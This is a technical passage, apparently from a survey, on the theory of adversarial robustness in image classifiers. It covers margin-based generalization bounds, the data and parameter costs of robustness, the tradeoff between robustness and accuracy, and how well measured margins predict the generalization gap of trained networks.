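$$R = \left( \prod_{l=1}^{D} s_l \right) \left( \sum_{l=1}^{D} \left( \frac{a_l}{s_l} \right)^{2/3} \right)^{3/2}$$

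Here $s_l$ is the spectral norm of layer $l$, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The term $a_l$ is the ℓ2 norm of each unit's incoming weights, summed over the units in the layer.

For a linear classifier with two classes, $R$ is $\|w\|_2$. The ratio $\gamma/R$ is then an ℓ2 distance to the boundary, and the main term becomes $B$ divided by the product of this distance and $\sqrt{N}$. Widening the ℓ2 margin on the training set therefore improves the guarantee for new data.

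In a deep network, $R$ can be far larger than the true steepness, because the product of the spectral norms describes a worst case in which every layer stretches its input in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose that two hidden units both compute $10x$ for positive $x$, and the output is 10 times the first minus 9.9 times the second. The output is then $x$, with a slope of 1, but the two layers' spectral norms are 14.14 and 14.07, and their product is 199.

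With more layers, the overestimate can grow exponentially. Consider a ten-layer network whose layers each have a spectral norm of 2, trained on 50,000 images of norm 10, with logit margins of 10. Since $a_l$ is never smaller than $s_l$, $R$ is at least $2^{10} \times 10^{3/2}$, or about 32,000. The main term is then about 145 before any constants, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 1 would take about a billion training images. A bound like this can't predict the test error of networks. It might still rank them correctly, but that has to be checked by experiment.

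Other bounds use the PAC-Bayes method, which adds random noise to the weights. If the noise rarely changes any logit by as much as $\gamma/4$, a network with logit margins above γ keeps its labels. Larger logit margins allow more noise, and a network that tolerates more noise needs a less precise description of its weights, which tightens the bound. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, set out several results of this type, including one by Xiao and colleagues for robust error. With $h$ units per layer, the bound is

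$$\text{robust test error} \le \hat{L}^{\text{adv}}_\gamma + O\left( \sqrt{ \frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2 D^2 h \ln(Dh)\, \Phi + \ln(DN/\eta)}{\gamma^2 N} } \right), \qquad \Phi = \prod_{l} s_l^2 \; \sum_{l} \frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{s_l^2}$$

where $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. The first term, $\hat{L}^{\text{adv}}_\gamma$, is the share of training examples for which some perturbation within the budget lowers the logit margin to γ or less. An actual attack may miss that perturbation and so underestimate this share.

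This bound is even looser than the last one. For the same ten-layer network with 100 units per layer, the second term is at least 3,800 before constants. The bound also barely distinguishes robust accuracy from clean accuracy. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, and a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 55.4, so a budget of 0.5 changes $B + \varepsilon$ by less than 1%. If the same network has a much larger generalization gap in robust accuracy than in clean accuracy, the second term can't explain the difference.

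An earlier robust bound, by Farnia and colleagues, has an extra factor that grows with ε. It assumes that the input gradient of the loss never falls below some positive constant, and the bound grows as that constant shrinks. A very confident network has input gradients close to zero, so the assumption is a poor fit for such a network.

Adversarial training is meant to lower the first term of the robust bound, but these theorems don't rule out that it also increases the spectral norms. In a linear classifier, the adversarial loss contains the same norm that converts a score into a distance. In a deep network, the loss depends on the whole network's behavior near the training images, while the bound depends on each layer separately. The input margins can therefore grow while the bound gets worse.

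For linear models, the attacker adds an amount proportional to the weight norm to Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. Earlier bounds for deep networks also grew with depth, width and the spread of the data. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, finds the dependence on network size counterintuitive and removes all three factors from the comparison between ordinary and adversarial complexity. But the accompanying generalization bound replaces the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with a distance that shrinks as $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $n$ is the dimension of the data. With 784 dimensions, ten times as much data reduces that distance by only 0.3%.

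### Bounds that use the input margin

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* bases its bounds on the input margin instead of the logit margin. The reasoning resembles the pairing argument for SVMs. If a network labels every training image correctly with an input margin greater than $c$, it also correctly labels any test image within $c$ of a training image with the same true label, however many layers the network has. The test error is therefore at most the share of test images with no such neighbour.

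Using the bound in practice requires a lower limit on the input margin. The earlier inequality, logit margin ≤ Λ × input margin, gives one if we know an upper limit on the steepness Λ. We can get that limit from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. If the Jacobian's spectral norm is at most $J$ in the region around an image, Λ is at most $\sqrt{2}J$ there. The input margin is then at least the logit margin divided by $\sqrt{2}J$, as long as this distance stays within the region. Khazem proves a similar inequality using the steepness of the logit differences near one image. The Jacobian describes the whole network, so it accounts for cancellation between layers. For the small network above, it gives the true slope of 1, while the product of norms gives 199. But the limit $J$ has to hold throughout the region, and calculating the Jacobian only at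 the image doesn't guarantee that.

This kind of bound requires a very large number of images. To guarantee that two images in the same cell are at most $c$ apart, Xu and colleagues use cells with sides of length $c/\sqrt{n}$. For MNIST with $c = 1.4$, close to the average margin that Carlini and Wagner measured, this divides each of the 784 pixel ranges into 20 parts and gives about $10^{1020}$ cells for 60,000 training images. Handwritten digits occupy only a tiny part of this space, so the number of cells that matter is far smaller. If the digits lie near a surface of dimension $k$, that number grows roughly as $(1/c)^k$, and doubling the input margin divides it by about $2^k$.

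Even then, the guarantee covers only test images that are within $c$ of a training image of the same class. For those images, the much simpler method of copying the label of the nearest training image would also always be correct. No training image of another class can be within $c$ of the test image, because the network would then have to give the test image two different labels. Deep networks are useful largely because they also classify images that have no such neighbour, which this bound doesn't cover.

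## Proofs about data requirements and the conflict with accuracy

Margin bounds apply to a network that has already fitted its training data. They do not establish how many examples it takes to learn a robust classifier, or whether a robust classifier can be as accurate on unaltered inputs as an ordinary one. Researchers have proved answers to both questions for simple, artificial data distributions. The answers vary with the distribution, so much of the dispute is about which distribution resembles photographs.

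### Robust learning can need far more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds of points in $n$ dimensions. A coin toss picks the label $y$, either 1 or −1, and the input is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is the centre of class 1, with ℓ2 norm $\sqrt{n}$, and $z$ is Gaussian noise. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times $n^{1/4}$, so a single coordinate gives little information about the label.

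One labeled example is nevertheless enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weight vector, $w = yx$. Suppose $n = 10{,}000$, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. The score of a new input, multiplied by its true label, then averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier errs on fewer than one input in 1,000. It is this accurate because the small contributions of the coordinates add up while the noise mostly cancels.

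The weights are mostly noise, however, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of them. Their absolute values sum to about 40,700, so with ε = 0.25 the attacker lowers the score by about 10,200, and the classifier misclassifies roughly half of the inputs. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The same attack then lowers the score by only 5,400, and the robust error is well below 1%.

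Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for ε up to 0.25, averaging $N$ examples gives a robust error of at most 1% once $N$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n}$ (or 1, for very small ε). They also proved that no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing if $N$ is below another constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n}/\log n$. Ignoring the logarithm, if the number of dimensions grows a hundredfold with ε fixed, robust learning requires about ten times as many examples, while ordinary learning still requires only one example.

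In the proof of the lower bound, the attacker has the same training data as the learner. If θ comes from a standard normal distribution, the best estimate of it after $N$ examples has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt{N/(\sigma^2 + N)}$. As long as every coordinate is smaller than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input of class 1 and add it to every input of class −1. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, and even the best classifier can only guess. This stops working when $N$ reaches about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it works against every learning algorithm, which may be another reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

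Whether robustness requires much more data depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, each weakly correlated with the class. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But rounding every coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can learn robustly from one example. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits needed for robust accuracy, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

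Their other experiments fit the theory, though they can't confirm the rate. A network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 classified almost all its training images correctly even under attack, but its robust test accuracy was 47%. On SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, enlarging the training set continued to improve robust accuracy well after clean accuracy had levelled off.

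In the Gaussian model, the shortage of data is the only obstacle to learning a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If θ were known, using it as the weight vector would give such a classifier.

### A distribution with a built-in conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution for which no amount of data helps. The label $y$ is again 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. Each of $n$ further features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

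With $p = 0.95$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, each weak feature alone is almost useless, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is therefore right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean to $-0.03y$, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, even under attack with any budget below 1.

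No classifier can combine the two advantages. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, robust accuracy against a budget of at least 2η satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

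The figure of 19% comes from counting mistakes. In 5% of clean inputs, the first feature indicates the wrong class and the weak features indicate the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. Suppose an attacker reverses the weak features of every input. In 95% of inputs, the first feature is still right, but the input now looks like a clean input of the other class with a misleading first feature. The classifier therefore assigns at least four fifths of these inputs to the other class and is right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs. The remaining 5% cannot raise this limit, because all their features now indicate the wrong class, and a classifier that got more of them right would make too many mistakes on clean inputs.

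Adversarial training of a linear classifier on this distribution gives the weak features zero weight, much as a large budget made the two-point classifier ignore its second input. Ordinary training, by contrast, relies on the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for slightly larger η, an ordinary SVM has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained SVM has accuracy $p$ on both.

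Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of different sizes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad kinds of animal. With few training images, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. On the full MNIST training set, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 did not lower clean accuracy (99.36%, against 99.31% for ordinary training), but a budget of 0.3 lowered it to 97.37%. They interpret adversarial training as a useful form of data augmentation when data are scarce and as a restriction when there are enough data to exploit weak features. The experiment is consistent with their theorem, but a decline at the sizes they tested doesn't prove that the gap would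 remain with unlimited data.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes that this attack produces proper adversarial examples, because it can change an input's true class. For a typical attacked input in the example above, the weak features favour the other class by about 66 million to 1, while the first feature favours the original class by only 19 to 1, so such an input would almost certainly belong to the other class if it occurred naturally. On photographs, however, people judge whether the class has changed, and a perturbation of 8/255 usually doesn't change their judgment. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore.

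### A conflict caused by limited data

Clean accuracy can suffer even when a perfect robust model exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) proves this for noiseless linear regression, where the true weights make no errors on clean or perturbed inputs. The learner has more weights than examples and chooses the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that fit the data exactly.

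A version of their three-dimensional example shows how additional correct data can increase error on new data. The true weights are $(2, 0, 1)$, and the only training example is the input $(0, 0, 1)$ with output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(0, 0, 1)$. If the input $(1, 1, 0)$ is added with its correct output, 2, the smallest weights that fit both examples are $(1, 1, 1)$. The extra example halves the error in the first weight but makes the second, which was correct, wrong by 1. If the input coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the variance is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the expected squared error on new data rises from 4 to 11.

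In general, let $v$ be the part of the true weights that the extra data reveal, $u$ the part that remains unknown, and Σ the covariance matrix of the inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that

$$\text{clean error before} - \text{clean error after} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2u^\top \Sigma v$$

The first term is never negative and measures what the learner gains. The second term can be negative, because fitting the extra data also shifts weights in directions that the data don't determine. In the example, $v = (1, 1, 0)$ and $u = (1, -1, 0)$, which gives $11 - 18 = -7$. The extra data can't do harm if the data determine all the weights, or if Σ is the identity matrix, so that errors in every direction count equally.

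A staircase function illustrates the effect of perturbations. Each perturbation moves an input slightly along its step, so the correct output stays the same. A smooth curve through a few unperturbed points is nearly a straight line and stays close to the whole staircase. If the curve must also fit the perturbed points, it has to be flat around each training point, which makes it bend away from the staircase where the data are sparse.

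Unlabeled inputs can remove this conflict. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier paper on the staircase problem, notes that an ordinary model needs only a few labels to fit the overall line, so it can label further inputs for robust training. This procedure, called robust self-training, trains an ordinary model on the labeled data, uses it to label the unlabeled data, and then trains a robust model on both. For noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the final model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's and that its robust error equals its clean error. Their theorem assumes unlimited unlabeled data, which determine Σ exactly, and perturbations that never change the correct output.

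The method keeps its predictions close to the ordinary model's, so errors count more in directions where the inputs vary more. In the three-weight example, it still fits both outputs exactly, with weights of about $(1.82, 0.18, 1)$, and reduces the error from 11 to 0.36.

On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabeled images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust self-training raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Clean accuracy was still below the 95.2% of ordinary training. With a smaller budget, robust self-training was more accurate on clean images than ordinary training at every training-set size tested.

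Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labeled data. Tsipras and colleagues observed what looks like the opposite trend, but the gap can first widen with more data and then close. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a concurrent proof by Min and colleagues that this happens for small perturbations in a simple model. If the perturbations are large enough to change the correct output, the gap never closes.

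### How far apart image classes are

A classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size up to ε only if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, an attacker can move two such images to the point halfway between them, where any classifier must get at least one wrong. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. Except for a few duplicated or very noisy images, all the distances were well above 2ε.

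| Dataset | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The MNIST classes would remain separated even with the more common budget of 0.3.

Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every input correctly under any perturbation smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input perturbed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and, because the classes are at least $2r$ apart, more than $r$ from the others. They conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods.

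The theorem requires separation between all possible inputs, whereas the measurements cover a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but it weakens their reply to Tsipras and colleagues more than they admit, because high-dimensional samples can be far apart even when their distributions overlap. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples from the Tsipras distribution with 10,000 weak features. Any two examples differ by random noise in every weak feature, and the largest of these differences is almost certain to exceed 4, even for the closest pair. The classes would therefore seem separated by far more than a perturbation budget of 0.06 requires, although Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy and robustness conflict for this distribution.

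The measurements show that these training and test sets contain no direct contradictions at the usual budgets, but they don't establish whether the highest accuracy on new images requires weak, easily reversed patterns. Tsipras and colleagues assume that it does and that the budget is large enough to reverse those patterns. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that perturbations preserve the correct answer, and they cite human vision as evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Yang and colleagues assume that the separation in the samples also holds, at least approximately, for new images.

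If a good robust classifier exists, current training doesn't find it. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a generalization gap of 16.3 percentage points in clean accuracy and 49.9 in robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network had a clean gap of only 6.2 points, even though its outputs changed about 16 times as fast near the test images. Yang and colleagues point out that limiting this rate widens the margin and helps generalization in linear classifiers, while the methods that limit it in neural networks seem to hurt generalization.

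Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced the robust gap of adversarial training from 25.7 to 6.5 points on SVHN, and standard and robust accuracy both rose. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell only from 49.9 to 44.1 points, and robust accuracy fell from 43.5% to 43.1%. Poor generalization is therefore part of the problem, but this experiment doesn't show that it is the whole problem.

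### The best possible robust classifier

Two mathematical papers from 2026 study the best robust classifier among all possible classifiers, not just those a particular network can represent. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares this classifier's decision boundary with that of the Bayes classifier, which has the highest possible clean accuracy.

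When the input is a single number, we can calculate how far the boundary moves. Suppose 75% of inputs belong to class A and 25% to class B, with both classes normally distributed with variance 1, A around 1 and B around −1. The Bayes classifier chooses A when the input is above −0.549. If an attacker can change the input by up to ε = 0.1, the best robust threshold is −0.610. The boundary moves by 0.061, but the clean error is 12.7% in both cases, to one decimal place.

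Morris and colleagues proved that, for two classes, the boundary moves by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it may have corners. The result requires that the inputs have continuous densities and that the difference between the two class densities grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The constants depend on the distribution.

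Tsipras and colleagues prove a bound on robust accuracy that covers every classifier. Morris and colleagues contrast this result with their own and describe it as a conflict among linear classifiers, but the two theorems don't contradict each other. Morris and colleagues describe what happens for a fixed distribution as the budget becomes small, while the budget in the Tsipras model is at least twice the shift in the weak features. The first feature in that model also has only two values, so it has no continuous density. The theorem by Morris and colleagues limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy.

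Their version for finite training sets requires a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^{-Cn}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and only 13 dimensions, that is more than $10^{19}$ examples, ignoring constant factors.

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) approaches the same kind of problem through optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another most efficiently. The two are connected through pairs of inputs that an attacker can move to the same point. In a training set with two classes, examples of opposite classes can be paired if they are within 2ε of each other, with each example used at most once. The largest possible number of pairs equals the smallest number of robust errors that any classifier can make on that set. For the image sets of Yang and colleagues, this minimum is zero, apart from the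 few examples they set aside.

Kim and Kwon studied how the optimum for a random training set relates to the optimum for the whole distribution. They proved that its fluctuations around its own average follow a normal distribution in the limit of large samples. Because that theorem doesn't give the distance between this average and the true optimum, they proved a second one, centred on the true value, for a smoothed version of the problem. They also proved that the best robust classifier for a training set converges to the best one for the distribution, and derived bounds on the generalization error. For two classes with densities on connected regions, the best robust classifier is unique. The results allow every possible classifier, so they describe what can be learned from the data but don't establish whether gradient descent on a neural network would find the best classifier.

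### The number of parameters

A robust network may also have to be larger. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with $P$ parameters that fit $N$ noisy training examples in $n$ dimensions. Let $s^2$ be the average variance of the labels given the inputs, the part that no model can predict. If a model's mean squared error on the training set is below $s^2$ by at least $a$, its greatest steepness Λ satisfies, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

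$$\Lambda \ge \frac{a}{s} \sqrt{\frac{N n}{P}}$$

About $N$ parameters are enough to fit the examples, but keeping Λ bounded requires about $Nn$. For typical high-dimensional data, that many are also enough, because a model can store every example and place a smooth bump around it.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres and many others. In high dimensions, this property makes a function that changes slowly nearly constant over most inputs. To fit random labels of 1 or −1, the function must be far from its average on many examples, so the chance that a fixed function fits all $N$ labels is roughly $e^{-Nn/\Lambda^2}$. A model with $P$ parameters can represent about $e^P$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $P$ is at least about $Nn/\Lambda^2$. The argument also requires parameters of moderate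 size and a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry or is a mixture of such distributions. The bound does not apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level.

Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to real images in a passage they call highly speculative. MNIST digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and an effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, compared with $10^8$ to $10^9$ in the robust networks of the time. But they also mention an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With their figure of 14 million images, that gives only 560 million parameters, so the formula doesn't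 show that those networks were too small.

The requirement is much weaker under other assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that, for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to $N$ may be enough. The corresponding lower bound on steepness is on the order of $N^{1/n}$, which is about 1.01 for MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels, ignoring constants. A network may also need fewer parameters if it only has to keep the right label around each training example, rather than be smooth everywhere. For ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero, *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) gives a known lower bound on the number of parameters of order $\sqrt{Nn}$ when the protected region around each example is large enough.

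Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns the steepest place anywhere, which may be far from any image, so it doesn't directly limit input margins or robust test accuracy. They called the connection with robust generalization "a fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up with a lower bound on the gap between robust test error and robust training error:

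$$\text{robust gap} \ge s^2 - \left( \sqrt{\text{clean training error}} + \Lambda \varepsilon \right)^2$$

No model can predict the noise, so every model's test error is at least $s^2$, while a smooth model that has memorized the noise also has a low training error under attack. With $s^2 = 0.25$, a training error of 0.04 and Λε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. More and colleagues use this to show that the lower bound on steepness keeps its order of $N^{1/n}$ for the whole class of models, but depends on ε when they consider only models with small error. But the inequality can't explain why robust accuracy generalizes worse than clean accuracy, because its lower bound on the gap is largest when ε = 0, where it is 0.21 in the same example.

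## Margins measured in trained networks

The margin bounds for deep networks are too loose to predict test error, but margins might still show which of two networks generalizes better. Researchers have measured margins in hundreds of trained networks and compared them with test accuracy. A correlation does not prove that wider margins improve accuracy, because something else, such as data augmentation, may change both. To test whether wider margins improve accuracy, researchers have to train networks to have them and measure how accuracy changes.

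### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive a lower bound with an argument much like the one behind the earlier inequality between the logit margin and the input margin. They divide the predicted class's lead over each other class by the maximum steepness of that lead within a distance $R$ of the input. The lower bound is the smallest of these ratios and $R$.

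The greatest steepness is hard to find. Exact verification is practical only for very small networks, so Weng and colleagues estimate the steepness instead. Their CLEVER score samples gradients at random points around the image and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the region. If the sample misses a steep area, the score can exceed the true margin, so CLEVER estimates a lower bound but does not guarantee one. This is an obvious risk for networks with masked gradients, which can be almost flat at the sampled points and change sharply between them.

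DeepFool's first step gives an even cheaper estimate. This first-order estimate is the logit difference $z_i - z_j$ between the correct class $i$ and its strongest competitor $j$, divided by the length of that difference's gradient. For a curved classifier it can be too large or too small, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The earlier classifier $h(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$ shows how far apart the figures can be at $(1, 1)$:

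| Measurement | Distance |
|---|---|
| Certificate, with $R = 0.6$ | 0.60 |
| First-order estimate | 0.89 |
| True input margin | 1.30 |
| DeepFool | 1.43 |

For the certificate, the gradient within 0.6 of the point has a length of at most 3.35, and $2/3.35 = 0.597$.

### Margins as a predictor of the generalization gap

Jiang and colleagues used the first-order estimate to predict the generalization gaps of 756 networks. They trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. Within each group, they varied settings such as width, weight decay and data augmentation. The gaps ranged from 1 to 35 percentage points for the convolutional networks, 6 to 13.5 for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 1 to 75 for those on CIFAR-100.

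Jiang et al. (2019) measured margins at the input and at three hidden layers. A hidden layer's margin is the distance its output must move to change the predicted label. To cancel the effect of rescaling a layer's weights, they divided each distance by the square root of the total variance of that layer's outputs. They excluded misclassified training images and summarized the remaining margins at each layer with five statistics: the median, the two quartiles, and the smallest and largest values that were not outliers. They then used a linear regression to predict the generalization gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

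They fitted the regression to 90% of the networks in a group and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this for ten splits. The table gives the average $R^2$ on the networks left out. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average gap, and a negative value means worse than that.

| Margins used | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
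|---|---|---|---|
| Input and three hidden layers | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same, without dividing by the variance | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Best single hidden layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Input only | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Logit margins scaled by the complexity term of Bartlett's bound reached only 0.70 for the convolutional networks. A single regression for all three groups reached 0.93.

These figures show that margins contain information about generalization, but not that a wider margin always goes with a smaller gap. The regression can give statistics from the same layer coefficients with opposite signs. For the convolutional networks, a higher upper quartile of the input margins raised the predicted gap and a higher median lowered it, with the other statistics held fixed. The three CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier all fitted their training data almost perfectly. The one that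 did best on test images had wider margins at the hidden layers than the one that did worst, but slightly narrower margins at the input.

A simpler summary of the margins can work when the networks differ in only one way. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) compared 100 convolutional networks that differed in the scale of their initial weights. The area under the curve of sorted, normalized margins predicted which networks had lower test errors.

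Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, tested the regression on other networks, taken from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a 2020 competition with 550 trained networks in eight groups. With five statistics from each of up to three hidden layers, $R^2$ was above 0.9 for three groups but negative for two. Mouton suspected overfitting, since the smallest group left only 21 networks for fitting the regression. With two statistics per layer, $R^2$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.93 across the groups. With the input margin alone, it ranged from −0.25 to 0.86.

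### Why the average input margin predicts poorly

Fitting a regression requires a set of networks whose generalization gaps are already known. A stricter test ranks the networks by a single number, such as their average margin. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, ranked the competition networks this way and compared the order with test accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column gives results for the constrained margin, their modified version of the input margin.

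| Networks and data | Input margin | First hidden layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Network in Network, SVHN | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, batch normalization | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Fully convolutional, CINIC-10, no batch normalization | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Network in Network, Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
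| Network in Network, Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

An average of 0.24 means that ranking by input margin orders about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking by constrained margin orders about 83% correctly.

Mouton and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the nearest boundary. The border pixels of MNIST images are always black, so a network may have a boundary that an attacker can reach by brightening those pixels but that no new digit will ever cross. If this boundary is the nearest one, it determines the input margin even though it has no effect on test accuracy.

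The constrained margin therefore measures distance only in the directions in which the training images vary most. These are the first few principal components of the data, between three and eight in the experiments. If the rows of the matrix $P$ are these directions, the first-order estimate becomes

$$d(x) = \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\big\| P\,(\nabla z_i(x) - \nabla z_j(x)) \big\|_2}$$

The results in the table come from a version of DeepFool that searches only in these directions. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) had already used DeepFool to measure distances to the boundary within a sequence of subspaces.

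The restriction can reverse which of two classifiers has the larger margin. Suppose the data vary only in $x_1$, and compare $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ with $g(x) = x_1 - 0.4$ at $(0.8, 0.2)$. The input margin is 0.32 for $f$ and 0.4 for $g$. But along $x_1$, the boundary of $f$ is $1.6/3 \approx 0.53$ away, while that of $g$ is still 0.4 away. A new input can therefore differ more from this one before $f$ changes its label than before $g$ does.

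Further measurements support the explanation. When Mouton and colleagues replaced the first principal components with later ones, the margin's correlation with accuracy gradually fell, and for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10 it became negative. The correlation also fell as they added more components, until it matched that of the ordinary input margin. Boundaries were especially close along roughly the 100th to 1,000th components, which suggests that many adversarial perturbations lie there. But the explanation doesn't fit the CINIC-10 networks without batch normalization. For those, the constrained margin ranked the networks less accurately than the ordinary one, and using more components improved the ranking.

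Mouton and colleagues found that the crude first-order estimate of the input margin predicted accuracy better than the iterative DeepFool estimate, even though DeepFool measures the margin more accurately.

An average also combines small margins with different causes. Mouton trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after giving some training images wrong labels or replacing them with random noise. Mislabeled images had small margins and reduced the margins of correctly labeled images, and these smaller margins did indicate worse generalization. The noise images also had smaller margins than clean images, but on MNIST they did little harm to test accuracy. They are so far from all the other images that training does not push the boundary away from them.

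### What the correlations leave open

In Mouton's noise experiments, where the networks for each kind of data differed only in width, wider networks had larger input margins and generalized better. In the competition data, whether larger margins went with better or worse generalization depended on which setting changed. Among the augmented CIFAR-10 networks, a larger average input margin usually went with higher accuracy when only weight decay varied (correlation 0.75), but with lower accuracy when only batch size varied (−0.875).

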